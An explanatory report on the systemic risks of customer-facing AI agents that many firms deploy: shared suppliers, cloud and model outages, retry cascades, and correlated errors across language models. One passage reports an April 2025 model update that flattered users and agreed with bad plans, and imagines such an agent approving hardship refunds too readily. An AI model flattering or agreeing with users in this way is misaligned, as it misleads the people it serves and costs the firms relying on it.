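# Systemic Risks of Customer-Facing AI Agents Deployed by Many Firms

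## What are customer-facing AI agents, and when is their failure systemic?

A customer-facing AI agent is a program that a business uses to communicate with customers by chat, e-mail or voice, and that can act on their accounts as well as answer their questions. It is built around a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to its input. Older customer-service chatbots matched a question to a stock answer, whereas an agent can look up an order, change an address or issue a refund. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists several agents already in use. The satellite-radio company SiriusXM has one with access to account histories and authority over refunds, the insurer Allianz has one that assesses and settles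 simple claims, and the hardware chain Bunnings has one that helps shoppers choose products from its catalogue.

Most faults in a customer-facing agent affect only the firm that deployed it and that firm's customers. For example, if an airline's agent quotes the wrong baggage fee, the airline apologises and compensates the customer, and other firms are unaffected. Systemic risk is the risk of a failure that harms many firms or a whole service, not just the firm where it began. The systemic risk from customer-facing agents depends on what different firms' agents have in common and how they connect.

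### The loop and the layers beneath it

Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. The model plans the next step, the software around it carries that step out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent passes it to a person. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs this loop the "harness", and the extra software that supplies tools, memory and access to other services the "scaffold".

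Suppose a customer writes that an airline cancelled her flight and she wants her money back. On the first pass, the model outputs a request to find the booking, and the harness runs the search and returns the record. On the second, the model requests the fare rules. On the third, it compares the record with the rules and outputs an instruction to refund $450, which the harness sends to the payment system. Because no programmer wrote out that sequence in advance, the agent can handle a booking with an odd history, but it can also go wrong in ways nobody planned for. A firm can use the harness to limit what the agent does, for instance by requiring a person to approve any refund above a set amount.

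Several other companies usually help run the agent behind that chat window. The model tends to come from an outside developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents it catalogued rely on three families of models. An agent supplier, a company that builds or hosts agents for many businesses, may provide everything around the model through a product such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents. The agent acts in the name of the deploying firm, here the airline, which sets the refund policy and the limits.

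The airline often keeps its customer records, support tickets or payments on a shared customer system, a platform that many unrelated firms rent. The agent reaches the platform through an integration, a standing connection that lets one company's software read or change data in another's system. The agent opens that connection with an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account without the password. Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires or the issuer cancels it. In 2025, thieves took tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat product and used them.

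An airline chooses its own policy and perhaps its own supplier, but it does not choose which of its partners depend on the same model. Reid and colleagues point out that it cannot even see which ones do unless an agreement requires them to disclose it.

### One refund, three companies

One example illustrates the distinctions that follow. Suppose a traveller has bought a flight and a hotel night together for $600, and the airline cancels the flight. The traveller's own AI assistant, running on a phone, asks the airline's agent for a refund. The airline's agent finds the booking, asks the hotel partner's agent to release the room and return its $150 share, and asks the payment firm's agent to credit the traveller's card. The airline and the hotel keep their customer records on the same platform, and their agents use the same model.

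Parts of this chain exist, though the whole chain is still an illustration. Reid and colleagues describe consumer agents that check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems, built on OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026. They also describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which since that month has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Other parts face resistance. CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) that the airline says such agents pose security risks and could breach federal rules.

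### What makes a failure systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out the definitions that economists and lawyers drew from the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. Kaufman and Scott define it as the breakdown of an entire system as opposed to its individual parts. Schwarcz defines it as an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The first definition is broader, since it covers a case where one platform fails and forty airlines stop at the same moment, with no chain of losses between them. It is also more useful for customer-facing agents, because much of what could go wrong with them doesn't require a chain.

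Definitions also differ in how severe the harm must be. European financial law requires potential serious harm to the internal market and the real economy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) requires significant impairment of a whole system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or possible serious damage to social values, assets or goods. If forty airlines could not pay refunds for a morning, that would hardly meet the financial test, but it would meet the lower bar adopted here, which is harm to many firms or to a whole service. Some events that count as systemic under this bar will be only expensive and annoying. Hacker and colleagues offer four criteria that help to grade such events: the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether anyone can reverse it, and how far it can spread through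 connections that are hard to predict.

Large numbers alone do not make a failure systemic. Suppose a thousand firms' agents each get one refund wrong on the same day, for unrelated reasons. The errors may add up to a fair sum of money, but each firm has staff to correct its own, and the payment firm sees about as many corrections as usual. The next day is much the same, so the firms can budget for these errors.

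When firms' AI agents fail for related reasons, the average number of failures can stay the same while the worst days become much worse. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 per cent chance of a serious agent fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about 10 firms fail on an average day, and an average of about 19 fail on the worst 1 per cent of days. If a single shared fault causes every failure, the daily average is still 10, but all 1,000 firms fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. Between these extremes, if any two firms' faults have correlation *r*, the variance of the share of firms failing is *p*(1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*], where *p* is each firm's chance of failure and *n* is the number of firms. Adding firms shrinks only the second term in the bracket, so the variance due to correlation remains. Even at *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation of the daily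 number of failures is about 32 firms, compared with about 3 when faults are independent.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, prove a stronger version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst cases. For a population of agents on one model, they show that the part of this risk due to a shared shock does not shrink as the population grows, while the part due to unrelated faults averages away. Their parameters are illustrative, and they call calibration to real deployments the central open problem. The theorem therefore shows that adding agents cannot reduce the risk below some floor if they share a shock, but not how high that floor is for airlines and hotels.

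### Four routes from one fault to many firms

If the shared record platform in the refund case stops working, the airline's agent cannot find bookings and the hotel's agent cannot find reservations, even though neither has made a mistake or sent the other a message. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail at once because something they all depend on has failed. A bad update to the shared model would cause the same kind of failure.

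Correlated errors, where different systems err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, are harder to notice because every service keeps running and every dashboard looks healthy. Suppose the conditions of sale promise a refund after a "significant" change of schedule, and the model treats a five-hour delay as insignificant. The airline's agent then refuses travellers who are owed money, the hotel's agent refuses guests under a similar clause, and the agents of other firms that use the model and face that wording may do the same. Correlated errors can also occur when firms use different models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without any collaboration between the firms. Its contrasting claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional goes too far, since depositors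 in a bank run act alike without agreeing to.

A failure can cascade only if agents are linked, so that one acts on another's output. Suppose a flight is late and the airline's agent wrongly records it as cancelled. The hotel's agent accepts the record and releases the room, the payment firm's agent credits the card, and the traveller lands at midnight with nowhere to stay. The error has spread to three firms because each agent took the previous one's output as fact. How far a cascade runs depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects in turn. At a ratio of 0.5, one initial failure leads to about two failures in total, including the first; at 0.9, it leads to about ten. Nagaraj and Lee show that the spread stays bounded below a ratio of one, and that above it a large fraction of the population can fail.

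The remaining route requires no error. Travellers' assistants find that a second request often succeeds after the first fails, so they all ask twice. The airline's agent, instructed to hold down refund costs, becomes stricter. The assistants respond by asking earlier and more often, the payment firm's queue fills up, and travellers with straightforward claims wait for weeks, even though each agent has done what its owner wanted. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more in times of stress, the population faces a risk that does not average away, even if every agent runs on a different model and suffers only independent shocks. Using a variety of models, the usual answer to monoculture (the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or very similar models), would not remove this risk. The result is a theorem about a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the effect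 among customer-service agents.

The distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ. A spare platform helps during an outage but doesn't correct a misread clause, although a second model might catch the mistake. Checks between the airline and the hotel can stop a cascade, but they don't help two firms that never exchange a message. Real events can also combine routes. For example, an attack with a stolen token can spread through a shared dependency, as an outage does, but the thief chooses the moment and the targets.

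### Who governs the agents

The routes describe how harm spreads but not who can stop it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the airline's first agent sorts requests and passes refunds to a specialist agent that the airline also runs, the airline can inspect, change or switch off the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets. This would describe the airline, the hotel and the payment firm if a partnership contract covered their agents. Each firm could control its own agent but would depend on the contract to govern the others. In open environments, no central authority governs the whole system. The airline's agent may not know whom the other agent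 represents, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as potentially hostile.

One refund can therefore involve all three tiers. Reid and colleagues hold that a firm enters a tier through its own decisions about where to deploy, but a caution in the same study is hard to reconcile with that. An airline may build an agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance. Once a customer sends an assistant instead, the system includes an agent that the airline does not control, and the airline has changed tiers without making any decision.

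The tiers also fit cascades and mutual reactions better than failures of a shared model, because they classify interactions between agents. Two airlines that never deal with each other may each have perfect control of their own agents, but their agents may still fail at the same time when the model they share fails.

### How firms use these agents now

To describe how firms were using AI agents in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups that sell agents. The two main kinds they found were internal agents, which help staff write code, do research or arrange meetings, and customer-facing agents, which have a narrow task and strict guardrails. A typical customer-facing agent follows a handbook of standard procedures, draws its answers from the firm's own documents, and refuses to answer when it finds no relevant source.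 Some firms use a router agent to direct queries to a specialist agent, but misunderstandings have little room to build up because the router passes on the full context in a single hand-off and often only one agent is active at a time.

Deliberate links between agents are rare within a single firm and rarer between firms. When agents do business with other companies, they mostly deal with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with human representatives of Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers' representatives, most of whom are also human. The study's acknowledgments list ten people who advised on industry practice, so its account is informed but not comprehensive.

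*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found a similar pattern. It drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of the agents whose main users the survey recorded, 40 per cent served external customers and only 8 per cent served other software. About 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The respondents came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and models have improved considerably since, so the percentages are a rough guide to late 2026 at best.

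These findings matter more for some of the four routes than for others. Cascades between firms' agents, and spirals of agents reacting to one another, need connections that few firms have built, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited. Common-cause failures and correlated errors can happen without such connections. A narrow task limits what each agent can do wrong, perhaps to one mistaken refusal, but a thousand agents on the same model could still issue that refusal on the same day.

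The links may also come from customers' own agents. A bank or an airline must take a new agent through its risk and compliance departments, whereas a traveller can install one in an evening. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun to use firms' customer services. A firm could offer separate interfaces for people and their agents, but it cannot reliably keep undeclared agents off the human one.

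## What do different firms' agents share, and what happens when a shared supplier fails?

Few firms publish a list of the suppliers behind their customer-facing agents. Outsiders learn which parts are shared mainly when one breaks, because its supplier then has to tell customers what has stopped working and why.

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI, which sells other businesses access to its models, had a global outage. Zendesk (2025), whose software many firms use for customer support, reported about 33 hours of errors and delays in products built on OpenAI's models, including AI agents. Kustomer, a competing platform, had trouble for about nine hours. IsDown's *Outage in Kustomer* (2025), a copy of the company's notice, lists AI agents among the affected features and refers customers to OpenAI's status page. An airline using Zendesk and a hotel using Kustomer would have had different direct suppliers,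 but their agents could still have failed on the same day because both suppliers relied on OpenAI.

Intercom, another supplier, had a milder disruption. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) attributes 18 minutes of slowness and errors in Fin, its customer-service agent, to an outside model provider. Intercom then switched Fin to a different provider. It did not name the provider that failed, but the disruption occurred during OpenAI's outage.

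### What the agents share, layer by layer

All of these products run on a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Zendesk uses AWS, and even OpenAI depends on other companies' infrastructure. On 23 July 2026, some users of OpenAI's products, including the interface through which businesses use its models, had errors over 6 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blamed network maintenance at an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider was probably Microsoft. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) describes an Azure failure with the same cause that began in the same minute, and the network was also restored in the same minute. Barua's company, which sells outage monitoring, found 19 software services that acknowledged trouble from the Azure failure. The true number is probably higher, since not every service names the supplier that failed.

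The clearest count of model providers is still the one by Staufer and colleagues, who found three families of models. Their index counts products, not the businesses that use them, so an agent with ten customers counts as much as one with ten thousand. An agent can also lose its connection to a model that is still working. On 10 October 2025, Agentforce, the agent product of the customer-records company Salesforce, failed for some customers, apparently because a permission for OpenAI's models had been disabled, according to the company's notice in IsDown's *Outage in Salesforce* (2025).

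An agent supplier's choice of model affects all its customers. In March 2025, when Zendesk was piloting new agents on OpenAI's models, OpenAI (2025) reported that Zendesk's platform resolved more than 4.6 billion requests a year. Because of the pilot, that figure indicates how much work could come to depend on one model provider, not how much already did. Sharing a supplier also exposes a firm to problems caused by the supplier's other customers. Zendesk's *Post mortem March 12 2026* (2026) lists fixes made after a disruption to AI agents and support services in Europe, including stopping endless conversation loops and preventing one bot from affecting a whole region.

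A firm that buys its agent from one company and its support platform from another still depends on the platform, which holds its tickets and customer records. Forethought, for example, sells agents that work inside other companies' support platforms. IsDown's *Third-Party Outage* (2026) records that on 9 January 2026 an Intercom outage disrupted Forethought's chat and e-mail agents for Intercom's customers for about an hour. Intercom sells a rival agent, Fin, so a business that had chosen Forethought instead was still exposed to Intercom's failures.

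Many agents also share a connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI developer Anthropic published in 2024. It sets a common format for agents to request data and actions from other software. The standard itself can't have an outage, but firms that adopt it may install the same software libraries, and a flaw in a popular library would then be present at every firm that installed it. That is mostly a security problem, and a later section covers stolen access.

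These layers form a chain. The airline in the refund example might have a contract with Zendesk, which depends on OpenAI, which depends on a cloud host that the airline has never dealt with. Suppliers do not always know the whole chain either. Zendesk's report on an AWS outage, *Service Incident October 20th 2025* (2025), ends with a list of tasks that include finding out why customers outside the affected regions had problems and confirming which outside services Zendesk depends on.

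In a 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, Todd Phillips warned that reliance on a few providers of AI agents would give finance a single point of failure, and that the market for agents might tend towards oligopoly or even natural monopoly. Public data are too limited to show how far customer service has moved in that direction. Several large suppliers depend on the same few companies, but the data don't show what share of deploying firms would lose their agents if one of those companies failed.

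### From a failed supplier to an unanswered phone

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is the best-documented example of a supplier failure reaching customer service. Two copies of an AWS program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and left the address of a database service, DynamoDB, blank, so other software could no longer find it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours in total.

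Clearing up after the first fault took much of the extra time. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost its connections to many of them and tried to re-establish them all at once. It had so many to re-establish that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and eventually restored the system by limiting new work and restarting machines. Later in the morning, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because the network settings for new servers were arriving late.

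Businesses that used Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, had problems twice between midnight and early afternoon, Pacific time. Callers got busy tones, error messages or silence, and some human staff could not sign in. Zendesk's problems began a minute after AWS's and ended more than two hours later. Zendesk received 1,308 reports from customers, and the affected products included voice, chat and AI agents. AWS's own help desk moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account system there blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for nearly three hours.

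Four weeks later, on 18 November, an oversized configuration file caused failures at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. People could not reach ChatGPT, the social network X and other services. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. Such a failure can cut customers off from a working agent because they can't load the page with the chat window.

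Software usually retries failed requests automatically. If a program makes up to four attempts at each request, a failing supplier can receive up to four times its normal traffic. The attempts multiply when one program calls another that also retries. If the airline's harness makes four attempts, and its agent supplier's system makes four more for each of them, one traveller's question can result in 16 requests to a model that was already failing.

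Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how retries made a failure worse on 29 September 2026. The failure was in Sweden, in the Azure service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. A routine software release cleared stored account data at the busiest time of day, so requests for that data went to a backend service. Traffic to that service rose to about 20 times normal, and retries then added to the load. Machines ran out of network connections, failed their automatic health checks and restarted, which left fewer machines to carry the traffic. Engineers added capacity, but it helped little. Customers had intermittent failures for almost six hours, until the engineers changed the health check.

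Some suppliers can move their agents to another model provider, as Intercom did. If many do so at once, the new provider may run out of capacity. Suppose three equal providers each run at 70 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each would need 105 per cent of its capacity. None of the outages described here produced a recorded overload of this kind. Barua notes that backlogs can cause secondary failures when a large service recovers, but found no such failures in the incident reports from July 2026.

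More often so far, traffic could not be rerouted at all. On 30 October 2026 a company that hosts language models for Salesforce changed how it routed requests, and some Agentforce customers had errors for five and a half hours. Salesforce (2026) listed about 90 affected installations in the United States and four European countries. It looked for alternative models while it waited for the host to undo the change, but the fault covered several regions, and Salesforce could send requests only where its contracts and its promises about the location of customers' data allowed. Salesforce had earlier described automatic switching only between OpenAI's models and the versions on Azure, with Anthropic's and Google's models to follow. Such switching protects against the failure of one host, but much less against a fault in the models themselves. If Microsoft caused OpenAI's outage in July, the two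 hosts also partly share a cloud.

Zendesk was still working on its fallback a year after the June 2025 outage. After another OpenAI fault disrupted its AI agents for 42 minutes, Zendesk's *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026) listed next steps that included exploring automatic switching and checking whether its Azure fallback was properly set up.

When agents can't handle a request, it goes to human staff, if there are enough of them. According to OpenAI, the aim of the Zendesk pilot was to raise automation towards 80 per cent. If a firm reached that level and kept only enough staff for the remaining 20 per cent, those staff would face five times their usual workload whenever the agents stopped. A contractor might lend staff to one firm for an afternoon, but it could not do the same for hundreds of clients at once. Extra staff would not have helped some call centres in October 2025, because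 they had lost the system their staff needed to answer the phone. It is unknown how many firms have already cut their teams too far to cope.

### When the model changes but nothing stops

A change in a model's behaviour can be harder to notice than an outage. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described bad plans. OpenAI's tests before release did not track flattery. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

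In customer service, the same shift could cost firms money. Suppose the airline allows a refund in cases of "exceptional hardship". A model that has become more inclined to agree would accept more travellers' accounts of hardship, and would do so for every firm whose agent uses that version. The airline's engineers have changed nothing, so they have little reason to suspect a fault, and the first person to notice may be whoever pays the refunds. Hacker and colleagues call this level of systemic risk "single-model" risk. For example, a biased model used by many organisations would carry its bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Separately built models can also make similar mistakes, as the next section discusses.

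The GPT-4o episode is an example of the mechanism, but not of harm in customer service. The update went into ChatGPT, whereas businesses that build on OpenAI's models can choose a dated version that stays the same. This protects a firm from such updates until the provider retires that version, and every firm still using it has to switch by the same deadline. A dated version also does not protect against faults in the systems that run the model. In August and September 2025, bugs in the systems running Anthropic's model Claude made some of its answers worse.

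Intercom's agent, Fin, may be a later case. On 27 February 2026 it stayed up but for 48 minutes passed more conversations than usual to firms' human staff, according to IsDown's *Fin Performance Degradation* (2026). The notice gave no cause, so a model update is only one possibility. Whatever the cause, a deploying firm would have seen much the same thing, an agent that was still running and a growing queue for its staff.

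### A fictional cascade and its precedents

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a much larger, hypothetical disaster. In July 2028 a minor bug takes a major internet provider offline, and firms' AI agents respond by renting servers from other clouds. Agents at those clouds mistake the rush for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones. Companies with their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop and block ambulances. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents react to one another until all markets have to close. The article calls the story fiction and says experts could quibble with its details.

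The opening is realistic, since the outages of October and November 2025 both began with small faults in automated systems. Firms also do move work to another provider, as Intercom did in June 2025, but that switch involved one product and caused no known rush.

The mistaken defence has a partial precedent in OpenAI's outage of July 2026. Service had started to recover at 11.16 a.m. Pacific time when the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, came on in more regions and dropped traffic. Full recovery took another three hours, and OpenAI's engineers had to arrange with the provider to lift the protection. Unlike the failure in the story, this one happened inside one provider's network, and OpenAI described an automatic safeguard rather than an AI agent making a judgement. People were able to turn the safeguard off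 the same day.

The later steps are conjecture. None of these outages led to a blackout, and that step looks like the weakest, because companies that own backup servers often keep them powered already. Driverless taxis did stall in San Francisco in December 2025, but because of a power cut, not a cloud failure. A later section on agents that react to one another covers trading agents. For customer service, the evidence supports only the early steps, in which a small fault at one supplier stops many services and an automatic defence then delays the recovery.

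### Could one large supplier be safer than many small ones?

A large supplier can afford engineers on call at all hours, spare data centres and tests that a small firm could not. AWS's public record lends this some support. AWS promises to publish a report on every failure with broad and significant effects on customers, and in July 2026 the newest report was still the one on the October 2025 outage.

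Model providers have had a worse year. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records about three hours of errors on 16 February, and Pingoru's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices, records nearly ten hours on 27 March. Between those dates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had problems on Azure in seven regions for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft. OpenAI also had a second failure two days after its long outage in July, this one caused by an incompatible configuration update. AWS's list leaves out smaller incidents that status pages include, so the two records are not directly comparable. Still, the argument from size looks stronger for the established clouds than for the companies that supply the models.

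Spare regions also help less if the same change reaches them all. On 30 September 2026, one day after the failure in Sweden, a large batch of paused updates resumed across Azure and overloaded the systems that manage its network gateways. The trouble spread to 33 regions over nearly six hours. Microsoft told customers they could not have avoided it. Some gateways recovered after about half an hour by returning to their last working settings. A large supplier can build this kind of safeguard once for all its customers.

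Sharing a very reliable supplier can reduce firms' total downtime, but it makes them fail at the same time. If 1,000 firms each use a small supplier that is down for 20 hours a year, at different times, they lose 20,000 hours of service in total. If they all move to one large supplier that is down for 5 hours a year, they lose only 5,000, but every firm loses the same five hours. The large supplier is still better unless each hour a firm loses does more than four times as much harm when the other firms are down too. That is probably not the case for shops that answer questions about opening times, but it might be for airlines during a storm, because stranded travellers would have no working competitor to call and the backlog could take days to clear.

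A firm can reduce its own agent's downtime by choosing suppliers that share a cloud. Suppose the airline's agent needs four suppliers, each of which is down for about nine hours a year. If they fail at different times, the agent is down for about 35 hours a year. If all four run on the same cloud and fail only when it does, the agent is down for about nine. The airline has good reason to prefer the shared cloud, and so does the hotel, even though both agents will then be down at the same time.

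## Do different firms' agents make the same mistakes?

Agents can also fail together by getting the same cases wrong, even when every service they depend on is running. The risk depends on how strongly their errors correlate, and with many firms even a weak correlation matters a great deal.

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault on any day, a correlation of only 0.1 between firms' faults raised the standard deviation of the daily number of faults from about 3 to about 32, while the average stayed at 10. The effect is large because each correlated pair of firms adds to the variance, and 1,000 firms make almost half a million pairs.

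If the correlation between any two firms' faults is *r*, then *n* firms average out bad luck as well as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent firms would. At *r* = 0.1, the 1,000 firms are equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

The same correlation can produce very different worst days. With a correlation of about 0.1, about 320 of the 1,000 firms could fail on one day in 100, and about 7 on each of the other days. Alternatively, all 1,000 could fail on one day in 1,000, and about 9 on each of the other days. The payment firm in the refund example could perhaps hire enough staff to handle 320 firms failing at once, but hardly enough for 1,000.

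Studies of language models usually measure correlation across cases rather than days, by giving two models the same question and checking whether both get it wrong. These shared errors produce a bad day only when many firms receive the same kind of case at once. If every firm's agent misreads a clause about flight schedule changes, each firm normally loses a little money every week, but when a storm delays hundreds of flights, the clause applies to thousands of travellers.

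### Can a better shared model leave everyone worse off?

In this calculation, correlation does not change the average. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when firms compete, sharing an algorithm can also lower the average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. The theorem requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is worth more on average than the second candidate on that ranking. It also requires that the firm choosing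 second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm prefers whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if both used human evaluators.

A small case shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth $200, $100 and nothing per day to an employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm's expected gain per day is then:

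| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | $124.1 | $122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127.7 | $123.6 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm whichever method its rival uses, so both adopt it, and each ends up with $123.6 instead of the $124.1 it would earn if both used humans. Because the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second takes the next name on the same list instead of assessing the remaining candidates afresh. As a result, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when two less accurate humans choose.

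The loss in this case is about half a per cent. The worked examples in the original paper also show small losses, about 4 per cent in one and far less in another. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the loss can be much larger if some hires cost more than they produce, and also that sharing makes no difference under one common model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measured the damage in a closely related model and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad".

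The theorem also does not fit refunds well. Two firms cannot hire the same person, but an airline and a hotel can both refund the same traveller. If a shared model judges claims more accurately, the firms make fewer errors on average, and the remaining risk is that they make them together. The theorem would apply more directly to agents that compete for the same customers, for example by deciding whom to offer a discount.

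### Do models from different developers err together?

Two firms' agents will share most of their errors if they use the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities and found that errors correlated at 0.91 between two runs of the same model and at 0.59 between two different models. The different models' errors were still far from independent.

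The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the answers came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

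Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Better models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

The 60 per cent figure means that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. It does not measure how often both models get a question wrong. Matching errors matter to the payment firm because they add up, whereas an overpayment by one agent partly offsets an underpayment by another.

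These models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones from three different developers: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses to a prompt was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Like a refund decision, each judgment had only two possible outcomes. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. At an error rate of 8 per cent, this means that when one model errs, another errs on the same case about 60 per cent of the time. In the sense used for the 1,000 firms, the three models were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. These estimates are rough because each model made only about 30 errors.

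In the same study, the errors of frontier models from different developers correlated about as strongly as those of Google's Gemini models. The errors of frontier models and of much weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download, correlated at only 0.07. Firms that want independent errors might therefore find them more easily in a weaker model than in an equally good one from another developer, but the weaker model would probably make more errors.

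*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the estimate minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between pairs of models, these errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

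Some of the questions had closed as early as 2019, so the models might have read the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Excluding these questions barely changed the average correlation, which rose from 0.77 to 0.78. But the correlation reflects shared ignorance as well as shared bias. Every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so forecasters who know little will seem to make the same mistakes. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither had copied the other and they shared no particular misconception.

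Spiro also asked whether people adopt the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. However, the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and are unlikely to defer to a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about whether a tired employee would defer to an agent when approving its refunds.

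Across five topics, the community's errors already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned them from human writing. Five topics is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared after its release. But if the pattern is real, an employee who reviews the agent's work may miss some of the same cases as the agent, even without having been influenced by it.

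Some pairs of models make different mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error scores of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12, while those of a group of less faithful models correlated at 0.90 on average. Other studies found the same two families closely correlated on other tasks, so a firm could not have predicted the low correlation from the developers' names.

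### How much of the agreement is just hard questions?

Two models could make mistakes on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met might both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which each model gets wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each gets wrong 55 per cent of the time. On any given question, the models' errors are independent. Each model errs 15 per cent of the time over the whole test. If every question were equally hard, both models would be wrong on about 2 per cent of questions. Because difficulty varies, both are wrong on about 6 per cent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.31.

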